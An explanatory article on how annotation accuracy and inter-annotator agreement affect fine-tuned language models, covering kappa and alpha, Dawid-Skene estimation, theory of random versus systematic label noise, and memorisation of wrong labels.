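# How Annotation Quality Affects the Accuracy of Fine-Tuned Language Models, and How to Measure the Effect

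## What annotation quality is and why its effect is uncertain

Annotation quality is how correctly and consistently people label data. Developers use labeled data to fine-tune language models, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset suited to a particular purpose. They pay for skilled annotators, detailed instructions and second opinions because they expect better labels to produce a more accurate model. That expectation is reasonable, but the size of the effect is hard to predict, and few of the people who build datasets measure it.

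### Fine-tuning and the data people make for it

A general-purpose language model first learns from a very large body of text. This gives it a broad command of language but doesn't teach it how a particular bank sorts its customers' messages. To fine-tune the model, a developer collects examples of the task with the desired outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to bring its outputs closer to those examples. If some of the examples are wrong, the algorithm also adjusts the model towards the wrong outputs.

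Developers can also skip fine-tuning and describe the task to a large model in a prompt, but fine-tuning still works better in some cases. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small models to mark grammar concepts in text, and both outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger OpenAI model that was given the task in a prompt. A better process for producing the training data raised the share of concepts that the small models found by 37 and 40 percentage points on one test set. That process changed several things at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to label accuracy alone.

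Annotators make three main kinds of fine-tuning data. To make a class label for the bank, an annotator reads a customer's message and picks a category, such as "card not working", from a fixed list. To make a preference label, the annotator reads two possible replies to the message and marks the better one. Developers typically use preference labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use its scores to train another model. To make a written answer, the annotator writes the reply that the model should imitate. Two annotators may write different replies that are both good, so agreement between annotators is a poor check on written answers. Class labels are the simplest case, and the basic vocabulary comes from them.

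### Right and wrong labels

The bank example has a real counterpart in BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 customer queries in 77 categories, some of which partly overlap. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced the dataset. *Label Errors in BANKING77* (Ying and Thomas, 2022) found the query "Can you tell me the status of my new card?" under lost or stolen cards, and "how many days processing new card?" under faults with contactless payment. Both labels are plainly wrong, but other cases are less clear. Two nearly identical questions about how long a card will take to come are labeled "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", which is more the fault of the list of categories than of the annotator.

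Researchers judge whether a label is wrong by comparing it with a gold label, the one they treat as correct, usually because experts chose it after discussing their disagreements. Annotation accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold labels, and the noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong, so a training set with 90% accuracy has a noise rate of 10%. Gold labels are human judgments too, so the reliability of an accuracy figure depends on how well the experts judged.

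Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators who work independently give the same item the same label. Researchers often correct it for chance, for example with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires only a second annotator, not gold labels. However, two annotators who misread the instructions in the same way will agree and both be wrong.

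The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Random errors, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button, tend to cancel out over many examples. A systematic error recurs in the same direction on similar items, so a model can learn it as if it were part of the task. For example, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) describes two student annotators who misread the guidelines and rated every topic that a restaurant review did not mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank.

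F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of all correct items that it found. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Training on the same data with another seed gives a slightly different model, so a one-point gain from a single run may be luck.

### From annotator to test score

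A gain in label quality can shrink or vanish at each step between the annotator and the published score. Annotators label the items, the developer merges their labels into one per item, an algorithm trains the model on the merged labels, and someone runs the model on a separate test set and compares its answers with the test labels.

The benefit of better annotation can shrink before training starts. Researchers settle disagreements between annotators through a process called adjudication, often by collecting three labels per item and keeping the majority's choice. Suppose there are two categories and each annotator errs independently on 10% of the items. The majority is then right about 97% of the time. If better instructions cut each annotator's error rate to 5%, the majority is right about 99% of the time, so a five-point gain per annotator becomes a two-point gain in the training set.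 Voting does not correct errors caused by a misreading that the annotators share.

Not every remaining error makes the fine-tuned model less accurate. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) replaced a fifth of the correct labels in a training set of 2,818 examples with wrong ones, then fine-tuned a model on the result. The model lost 3.4 points of accuracy when the wrong labels were random, and 7.4 points when the mislabelled examples from each category all received the label of one easily confused category. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between them is uncertain. A much simpler classifier based on word counts lost 6.9 and 10.1 points on the same corrupted labels. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as on the errors.

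Sometimes a model has little room to improve. *RuleChef* (2026) prompted a general-purpose language model to sort 200 BANKING77 queries from 25 of the categories, and the model got over 98% right without fine-tuning. Better training labels could therefore add less than two points on that test. The full task has 77 categories and is harder. *RuleChef* cites 86–87% accuracy for earlier models fine-tuned on ten examples per category.

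Even when a model improves, errors in the test set can hide the gain, because test labels also come from annotators. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. A model that answers a mislabeled item correctly is marked wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) measured the effect on a task that involves picking the dictionary sense of a word in context. It scored one fixed set of predictions against successively better gold labels for the same 4,861 items. The final round of corrections raised the scores of large language models by 1.7 to 3.8 points, and those of systems trained specifically for the task by only 0.3 to 0.7. The label errors had therefore hidden more of the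 large language models' accuracy than of the specialized systems'.

Correcting only the training labels can make a better model look worse. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of image recognition, found that models generally scored best when their training and test labels came from the same source. If the test labels are left uncorrected, the model is scored against errors that it no longer sees in training. However, some models in the study improved on both the old and the new test labels after training on the corrected data.

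An experiment on BANKING77 is hard to interpret because it does not separate these steps. Ying and Thomas used two automatic methods to flag 1,428 of the 10,003 training queries, about 14%, as possible errors. When they dropped the flagged queries, their classifier's F1 rose from 87.8 to 92.0. Some of that rise probably reflects an easier test. They measured F1 by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation, so dropping the flagged queries removed confusing items from the test data as well as the training data. Their classifier was also a set of decision trees on top of fixed text representations, not a fine-tuned language model. And a flag does not prove an error. When Northcutt and colleagues asked people to check the labels that their own algorithm had flagged, only 51% were wrong. Researchers kept using the original BANKING77 labels.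 *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) acknowledges the criticism of them and keeps them "for consistency with prior work".

### How the makers of datasets check quality

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) is the most detailed survey of current practice. It examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, all from well-known venues in language processing, and recorded which quality measures each paper reported. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the data. Of these, 161 used annotators only for labelling, 81 only for writing text, and 56 for both.

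| Practice | Papers reporting it (of 298) |
|---|---|
| Inter-annotator agreement | 156 |
| A separate step to check the annotations | 125 |
| Pilot study before the main annotation | 67 |
| Training for annotators | 55 |
| Estimate of the error rate in the dataset | 54 |
| Control questions with known answers | 28 |

52% of the papers reported agreement, but only 18% reported an error rate, which is the figure closest to annotation accuracy. The share reporting agreement would be higher without the text-writing projects, where agreement usually does not apply. The median reported error rate was 6%, and the mean was 8.27%.

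Many of these figures rest on little data. Error rates were estimated from a median of 200 items. No paper gave a confidence interval for its agreement value, and about half of those that used agreement reported the number without interpreting it. Klie and colleagues point to TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but researchers who later inspected the whole dataset put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues treat this as a lesson about sample size, but sample size can explain only part of the gap, because a sample of 300 with 6.7% errors is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 10%. The two groups probably also judged the labels by different standards, in which case a larger sample would not have closed the gap.

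Klie and colleagues also graded each paper overall, rating about 25% as excellent, 45% as sufficient and 30% as subpar. Subpar papers reported no agreement, error rate, inspection or other check beyond, at most, combining several annotators' labels. A single author assigned the grades, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own, and Klie and colleagues concede that the line between excellent and sufficient is fluid. They could assess only what papers reported, so the grades may understate the care taken. However, their sample favours popular datasets from selective venues, and they expect quality elsewhere to be lower.

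In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a more recent, larger and broader audit, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found no agreement measure for 502 of the 766 tasks from 2018–2021 (66%), or for 1,103 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022–2025 (58%). Some of these tasks had only one annotator or asked for free text, so the true rate of omission is lower. Papers in which people rated model outputs documented their annotation less fully than papers that built datasets, which matters because those ratings are often the test score.

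Neither survey measures the benefit of good annotation. Klie and colleagues recorded which practices researchers used but did not study how those practices affected the quality of the data, which they say only a few works have investigated thoroughly. Studies that train a model on the labels are rarer than studies that report agreement. One that does, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), collected labels for hate speech and offensive language under five versions of the labelling set-up and fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on each. The resulting models differed considerably in performance, but each was tested on labels from its own set-up, so the differences combine the effects of the training labels and the test labels. *propella-1* (2026), a release of labels meant to help developers choose training documents, is more typical. It evaluates the labels by their agreement with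 another model, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, and acknowledges that it has not yet tested whether using them improves training.

### Two questions

It is therefore still unclear whether better annotation produces a better model when the test labels are good enough to show the improvement, and how many points of model accuracy each additional point of label accuracy adds.

In the experiment with deliberately corrupted labels, lowering label accuracy by 20 points reduced model accuracy by 3.4 points when the errors were random and 7.4 when they were systematic. This gives a rough first estimate of the effect, about 0.17 and 0.37 points for each point of label accuracy. These rates come from heavy corruption of one dataset, and they may be quite different for the smaller improvements that developers more often consider paying for, such as from 92% to 96%. If the rates were the same, that four-point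 improvement would raise model accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points, a difference small enough that a change of seed might produce it.

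## What agreement between annotators says about accuracy

Researchers can't estimate the effect of a point of label accuracy without first knowing the accuracy, but dataset makers report agreement about three times as often as an error rate. Some have treated agreement as a measure of accuracy. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) point to an annotation manual for dialogue in which kappa was used to "assess labelling accuracy". Agreement does provide information about accuracy, but how much depends on how the annotators make mistakes.

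### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. For *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset for studying how children work together, two annotators judged whether a child was collaborating in each of 1,418 instances.

| | B: collaborating | B: not collaborating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: collaborating | 644 | 59 | 703 |
| A: not collaborating | 38 | 677 | 715 |
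| Total | 682 | 736 | 1,418 |

They agreed on 644 + 677 = 1,321 instances, so raw agreement, Pₒ, is 93.2%. Luck accounts for part of that. Annotator A chose "collaborating" 49.6% of the time and annotator B 48.1%. Two people who handed out labels blindly in those proportions would agree on 0.496 × 0.481 + 0.504 × 0.519 = 50.0% of instances. This is the expected agreement, Pₑ. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators filled:

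κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.932 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.86

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements, 97 out of 1,418 or 6.8%. Dₑ is the share expected if we pooled both annotators' labels and paired them at random. The pool has 1,385 "collaborating" labels and 1,451 others, so a random pair differs 50.0% of the time, and alpha is also 0.86.

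The two measures usually give similar values. The main reason to prefer alpha is that it handles any number of annotators, missing labels and degrees of disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which four annotators give twelve items values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as unordered categories and 0.85 if they are treated as points on a scale, where confusing 2 with 3 is a smaller error than confusing 1 with 4. In his simplest example, two annotators agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095 because both use one label most of the time and would often have matched by chance.

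### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

The usual thresholds for agreement, 0.67 and 0.8, come from content analysis, a branch of social science in which researchers code texts by hand and look for correlations between the codes. Krippendorff wrote in a 1980 textbook that such correlations tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8, and he allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67 upwards. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged computational linguists to adopt the methods of content analysis, and they adopted its thresholds too. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) recounts that Krippendorff had offered 0.67 with great caution and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

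Medical researchers often use a more generous scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". A kappa of 0.7 is substantial on this scale but barely usable on the stricter one. Klie and colleagues call all such thresholds arbitrary, and most of the alpha values in their survey of datasets fell below 0.67. None of the thresholds came from measuring how labels affect a trained model.

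### From kappa to accuracy

Under simple conditions, kappa does convert into accuracy. Take two equally common classes and two annotators who each label a share *a* of items correctly, whichever class the item belongs to, and whose errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability a², and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)², because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. Each annotator uses each label half the time, so the expected agreement is 0.5. Then:

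Pₒ = a² + (1 − a)²

κ = (Pₒ − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4a² − 4a + 1 = (2a − 1)²

With more classes, two annotators who are both wrong usually give different wrong answers, so chance agreement falls and the same accuracy *a* yields a higher kappa. For *k* equally common classes with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, κ = ((ka − 1) / (k − 1))². The last column of the table uses 77 classes, the number in BANKING77.

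| Accuracy of each annotator | Raw agreement, 2 classes | Kappa, 2 classes | Kappa, 77 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With two classes, a kappa of 0.67 corresponds to an annotator accuracy of about 91%, and a kappa of 0.8 to about 95%. With 77 classes, annotators who are 90% accurate exceed a kappa of 0.8. A fixed kappa threshold therefore corresponds to quite different accuracies on different tasks, even when every assumption holds.

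Kappa also does not show how accurate each annotator is. If the two have accuracies *a* and *b*, the two-class formula becomes κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). A kappa of 0.64 could come from two annotators who are each 90% accurate, or from a perfect annotator paired with one who is 82% accurate.

### Shared errors, rare classes and questions without an answer

The weakest assumption is that annotators' errors are independent. If two annotators of accuracy 0.90 make exactly the same errors, they agree on everything and kappa is 1. If their errors never fall on the same item, they agree on 80% of items and, with balanced classes, kappa is 0.6. Any value in between is possible at the same accuracy. In a two-class task, exactly one annotator is wrong on each item they disagree on, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. Agreement therefore sets an upper limit on their average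 accuracy but no lower limit. The *ChildGaze* annotators disagreed on 6.8% of instances, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 96.6%, but it could be much lower given the results in the table.

Annotators make the same errors for ordinary reasons. The two students who misread the guidelines for restaurant reviews would have agreed on every topic they both wrongly marked "neutral". *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a corpus of names in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement.

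Rare classes distort kappa in the other direction, lowering it even when annotators' accuracy is unchanged. Suppose 5% of messages are abusive, and two annotators are each 95% accurate on both classes, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of messages, the same as with balanced classes, but kappa is 0.45 instead of 0.81. In a more extreme example, one annotator marks 4 of 100 messages as abusive and the other marks a different 4. They agree on 92% of messages, but kappa is slightly below zero because chance would produce 92.3% agreement.

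In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, two annotators checked outputs and nearly always judged them correct, yet kappa was 0.000 on some subsets. In those subsets, one annotator gave every output the same label. Raw agreement and expected agreement then both equal the share of outputs to which the other annotator gave that label, so kappa is exactly zero however often the two agree.

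Researchers disagree about what a low kappa on skewed data means. Passonneau and Carpenter treat it as evidence that a good dataset doesn't need a high kappa, since most of the labels are still right. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They show that when one class is rare, kappa is roughly the share of items marked rare by one annotator that the other also marked rare, so it measures whether annotators can recognise the rare class. Their argument is stronger when the model has to find that class. In the example of abusive messages, each annotator marks 9.5% of messages as abusive, and half of those labels are wrong. A filter trained on either annotator's labels would learn from these examples of abuse, even though 95% of the labels in the whole dataset are right.

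The study of AI harms also reported Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that assumes less chance agreement when one class dominates, and it stayed high. This suggests that the annotators agreed on the common class, but it cannot show that both recognise a class that one of them never used.

Some labels have no right answer, so accuracy is undefined for them. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, then repeated the work weeks or months later. The expert's two sets of labels agreed at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. Three families of language models agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.50 to 0.85, partly because their runs took place at nearly the same time. The human figures may not be typical, since they come from a single expert who also designed the labelling scheme. Neither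 range can be converted into an accuracy, and consistent labels from a language model do not necessarily train a better model.

### The same kappa, good and bad training data

Even where a right answer exists, the kind of disagreement between annotators can affect a trained model more than the amount. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, using artificial data whose true labels they knew. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five roughly equally common labels. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, making 200 versions with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items with their corrupted labels and scored it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels, as researchers must with real data, and once against the true ones.

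Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappa, because they contained no pattern to learn. The network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones because it was often right where the test label was wrong. A researcher with only the corrupted labels would have underestimated the model's accuracy.

In the second condition, the simulated annotator overused the least common label. The network learned this bias along with the task, and because the test labels had the same bias, its measured score was higher than its real one. The kappa below which this happened depended on how strongly the feature predicted the label. It was about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong, within the range researchers commonly tolerate when it was moderate or strong, and could be above 0.8 when it was weak.

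The simulation is far simpler than fine-tuning a language model, so its turning points should not be taken as estimates for real models. The direction of its result agrees with the fine-tuning experiment on deliberately corrupted labels, where systematic errors harmed the model more than the same number of random ones.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for patterned disagreement by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. This requires at least three categories, because with two the labels on a disagreed item are always opposites. The test should also account for the absence of matching pairs, which the selection excludes. With two categories, a developer can instead compare how often each annotator alone chose a given label. In the *ChildGaze* table, annotator A alone chose "collaborating" 59 times and annotator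 B alone 38 times. If the instances are independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is a slight hint that A favors that label more than B does.

Artstein and Poesio accept the simulation but object to dropping agreement because of it. A model can learn a pattern well from labels that mean very little, so agreement is still needed to test whether the guidelines identify something real that different people can see.

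In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) agree that researchers should study disagreements, but they want a cleaner test set and an estimate of the noise left in it. Their model divides items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, which each annotator labels at random with equal probability. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items in two balanced classes and disagree on 100, which gives a kappa of 0.8. Random labels match half the time, so about 100 of the 900 agreed items are also hard. That makes about 200 hard items and 800 easy ones, and kappa equals the share of easy items.

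About 11% of the agreed labels are then due to luck, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 13.8%. To keep that bound to 5%, the two annotators could disagree on at most 33 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93. Adding annotators helps a great deal, because several people who are guessing rarely all choose the same label. If five annotators label the 1,000 items and all five agree on 660, kappa is only about 0.64, but at most 5% of those 660 labels are due to luck.

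The earlier formula and this model give different accuracies for the same kappa. If errors are independent and spread evenly over all items, a kappa of 0.8 implies that annotators are 95% accurate and that about 3 of the 900 agreed labels are wrong. If errors are confined to hard items, annotators are 90% accurate and about 50 of the agreed labels are wrong, assuming hard items have right answers. The easy-and-hard model is probably closer to real annotation. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that people annotating metaphors withdrew some of their own markings when they reviewed them four to eight weeks later. But the model assumes that nobody errs on an easy item, so it doesn't account for errors from a shared misreading of the guidelines. Testing only on agreed items also makes the test easier, as dropping the flagged queries probably did for BANKING77.

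### Estimating accuracy directly

The most direct way to learn the accuracy of labels is to check some of them. A developer draws items at random, experts label them without seeing the annotators' labels, and the share that match estimates the accuracy. For *n* checked items and an observed accuracy *p*, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For small samples, or accuracy close to 100%, an exact binomial interval is safer. If 80 labels out of 100 match, the exact interval runs from about 71% to 87%. A developer who wants to know whether new instructions raised accuracy from 92% to 96% needs a much larger sample. With 200 items, the margin of error around an observed 92% is 3.8 points, nearly as large as the improvement. With 500 items, the margins are 2.4 points around 92% and 1.7 around 96%, and the two intervals barely overlap. Klie and colleagues recommend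 checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, reduced the number of examples that experts had to review. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. A group of language models relabelled the examples, and two experts judged only those where the models disagreed with the original labels, without seeing either set of labels. The experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset. The lower confidence bounds for the full datasets ranged from 3% to 16%. The true error rates may well be higher, because the experts never saw examples that both the models and the original annotators got wrong.

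With at least three annotators, you can also estimate accuracy without gold labels. Suppose three annotators label a balanced two-class task with independent errors, and kappa is 0.72 for the first and second, 0.54 for the first and third, and 0.48 for the second and third. Each kappa equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are the accuracies of the two annotators in the pair. Multiplying the two kappas that involve the first annotator and dividing by the remaining one gives (2a − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, where a is the first annotator's accuracy, so that annotator is 95% accurate. The same arithmetic gives 90% for the second and 80% for the third.

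Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already solved the general problem, with any number of categories and annotators who err differently on each. Their case was patient records, where several doctors note down the same fact and nobody knows the true answer. The procedure alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating the annotators' error rates:

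1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, usually the share of votes for each category.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how common each category is, and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each category.
3. Recompute the probability of every category for every item. Multiply how common the category is by the chance that each annotator would give the label they gave if that category were the true one, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
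4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter illustrate step 3 with two categories, the first covering 20% of items and the second 80%. Two annotators choose the first category for an item and a third chooses the second. The first two annotators wrongly give the first label to 40% and 30% of items from the second category, while the third mislabels only 10% of items from the first. Multiplying each category's share of items by the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for the first category and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for the second. After rescaling the products to sum to 1, the second category has a probability of 89%, so the majority vote is probably wrong. The same error rates and category shares give the three annotators overall accuracies of 63%, 69% and 82%.

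Passonneau and Carpenter applied the Dawid–Skene model to word meanings in context, with labels from up to 25 online workers per item. It gave one meaning a high probability for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional process. Dataset makers have been slow to adopt it. Klie and colleagues found two publications that used it and 68 that used majority voting, which they note is often hard to beat.

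The high probabilities depend on the assumption that annotators err independently once the true category is fixed. If most of them share a misreading, the procedure treats the misreading as the truth, and the one annotator who understood the guidelines gets a high estimated error rate. A gold sample of a few hundred items would expose the mistake, unless the experts who label it learned the task from the same faulty guidelines.

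## How wrong labels change what a model learns

The experiments above suggest that systematic errors harm a model more than random ones. The mathematics of noisy labels explains why, and can be used to estimate how much random errors reduce the effective amount of training data.

### Why random errors do limited harm

Take a task with two classes, such as abusive and acceptable messages, and suppose that each training label is wrong with probability η, whatever the message says. A classifier with a true error rate of R disagrees with a training label in two situations. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability R(1 − η), or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − R)η. If both are wrong they agree. Adding the two probabilities gives

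disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)R

If η is below one half, then 1 − 2η is positive, and a classifier with a lower true error rate also disagrees less with the randomly corrupted labels. With enough data, the classifier that best fits these noisy labels is therefore also the best one for the true labels. Angluin and Laird proved this in 1988, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a modern account.

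Label errors make classifiers harder to tell apart. With 20% noise, a classifier with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 20% disagrees with 32%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6, a factor of 1 − 2η = 0.6, where η is the noise rate. Because the sampling error of a measured rate falls only with the square root of the number of examples, detecting the smaller gap takes 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many examples. In general, the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so a noisy example is worth about (1 − 2η)² of a correct one, or 36% at 20% noise.

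Angluin and Laird's theorem gives the full count. Suppose a finite set of H classifiers contains a perfect one, and the learner picks whichever classifier disagrees least with the noisy examples. Its true error rate will be below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 classifiers, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 examples with clean labels and 23,500 with 20% noise. These counts are loose upper bounds, and Laird later lowered them. The ratio between them is more useful, but it is also approximate. When a perfect classifier exists, one clean label can permanently rule out a bad classifier, which a noisy label can't do, so clean labels may help more than the formula implies.

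With more than two classes, random errors spread over several wrong labels, so the right label stands out more clearly. If the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the same derivation for *k* classes gives 1 − kη/(k − 1) in place of 1 − 2η.

| Noise rate | Value of a noisy example, 2 classes | 3 classes | 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 86% | 89% |
| 10% | 64% | 72% | 79% |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 61% |
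| 30% | 16% | 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 4% | 16% | 32% |

The two-class column also applies to preference labels.

Random label errors change a model's confidence even when they don't change its decisions. At 20% noise, a message that is certainly abusive has an 80% chance of being labelled "abusive", so a model that fits the labels perfectly will give that label a probability of 80%. The decision stays the same because 80% is above one half. Khan and Misri's *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* shows this effect in an experiment with deliberately corrupted labels. Their models trained on clean labels had an average confidence 6.6 points above their accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% random errors, average confidence fell to 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below accuracy. Part of the fall may come from their training program, which also used some of the corrupted examples to adjust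 the confidence values.

### Why more data does not repair systematic errors

The proof depends on every item having the same chance of a wrong label. Suppose instead that annotators never flag an acceptable message but miss 30% of the abusive ones. If 60% of a certain kind of message are abusive, the best decision is to flag that kind. However, only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of these messages carry the label "abusive", so a model that fits the labels will let them through. It will flag a kind of message only if at least 50/0.7 ≈ 71% of those messages are abusive. With more data, the model estimates the 42% more precisely, but its estimate doesn't move towards 60%.

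Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out in general when the right decision survives. Let *p* be the share of similar messages that are abusive, ρ₁ the chance that annotators mislabel an abusive message, and ρ₀ the chance that they mislabel an acceptable one. If ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, the noisy labels still lead to the right decision when

(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / ((2p − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)) < 1

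When the two error rates are equal, the left side is zero, so the errors never change the decision. As the rates move apart, the model gets a wider band of borderline items wrong. A developer who knows both rates can correct for this by changing the threshold. In the example, that means flagging a message at 35% instead of 50%. A single threshold can't correct errors that depend on the message's content.

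Errors of that kind can do more damage than their number suggests. If annotators mislabel more than half of a recognisable group of items, the model learns the wrong label for the whole group. Diochnos shows how an attacker could use this by choosing groups that together hold slightly more than 10% of the items and flipping just over half of their labels. Only a little over 5% of all labels are then wrong, but the model errs on at least 10% of new items, however much data it gets. The same number of random errors would do no lasting damage. The student annotators who rated unmentioned restaurant topics as "neutral" concentrated their errors in much the same way, though without malicious intent.

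How the mislabeled examples are selected matters more here than whether anyone intends harm. Diochnos also considers an opponent who can decide whether to flip a label, but only on randomly selected examples. Against this opponent, the learner needs no more examples than it does with purely random errors.

In the opposite exception, random errors do lasting damage because the training method is too rigid. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes, one with 90% of the items and the other with 10%, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. About four fifths of the examples labelled as the rare class then belonged to the common one. Two flexible methods still approached the lowest possible error rate, 7%, as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis did not, because it assumes that the items of each class follow a bell curve, and the flipped labels had mixed the two curves together. A fine-tuned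 language model is much more flexible than linear discriminant analysis, so the general result is probably the better guide, but none of these proofs covers how developers actually train one.

### When a model memorises wrong labels

A large model can also memorise a wrong label, reproducing it for that training example without applying it to others. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied this by fine-tuning BERT to find names in text, with up to half of the training labels scrambled. Training had three phases. In the first, accuracy rose quickly on both the training data and separate validation data. In the second, both stayed level for several passes through the data, and BERT gave the right answers on the scrambled examples despite their labels. In the third, it began to memorise the scrambled labels, and its validation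 score fell. With 30% noise, stopping in the second phase lowered the validation score by only 0.9%.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same order in models trained on addition problems, some with wrong sums. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all of the mislabelled problems, although the training data gave only wrong sums for them. The models later memorised the wrong sums too but still solved new problems almost perfectly, so memorising errors does not always harm what a model has learned.

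*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why models learn the correct pattern before they fit labeling errors. Early in training, correct examples push the model's parameters in shared directions, while each random error pushes in its own direction. The model therefore starts fitting individual errors only once little of the shared pattern remains to be learned. The proof covers a simplified version of training that is accurate while the parameters stay close to their starting values.

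This order is the reason for early stopping, in which the developer ends training when the score on a validation set stops rising. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) report in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* that a noisy validation set was often good enough to find the peak. That fits the theory, since random errors don't change the ranking of classifiers, and early stopping ranks the versions of a model saved during training. Systematic errors in the validation set could change the ranking, because the version with the highest score might be the one that had copied the errors best.

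The tendency that keeps a model from learning rare wrong labels also makes it slow to learn from rare correct ones. BERT needed about 25 examples of a class to predict it at all, and about 100 to predict it with reasonable accuracy. Stopping training early to avoid memorising errors may therefore also keep the model from learning some rare classes.

Models don't always learn the correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), another study of arithmetic, found that models memorised the wrong labels faster than the correct ones and that their accuracy on new problems improved only much later. Pretraining may explain part of the difference, because when Tänzer and colleagues trained a model with BERT's architecture from scratch, the second-phase plateau disappeared.

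Developers can also limit memorisation by training fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. If a weight matrix has *d* rows and *k* columns, the correction is the product of a *d* × *r* matrix and an *r* × *k* matrix, where the rank *r* is small. The correction has only r(d + k − r) independent values. For a 768 × 768 matrix at rank 8, that is 12,224 instead of 589,824. Steele proves that such a correction cannot fit every labelling of more than r(d + k − r) examples. In his experiments on news topics, corrections of rank 2 and 4 could not fully fit the noisy training labels, but rank 32 and 64 came close even at 40% noise.

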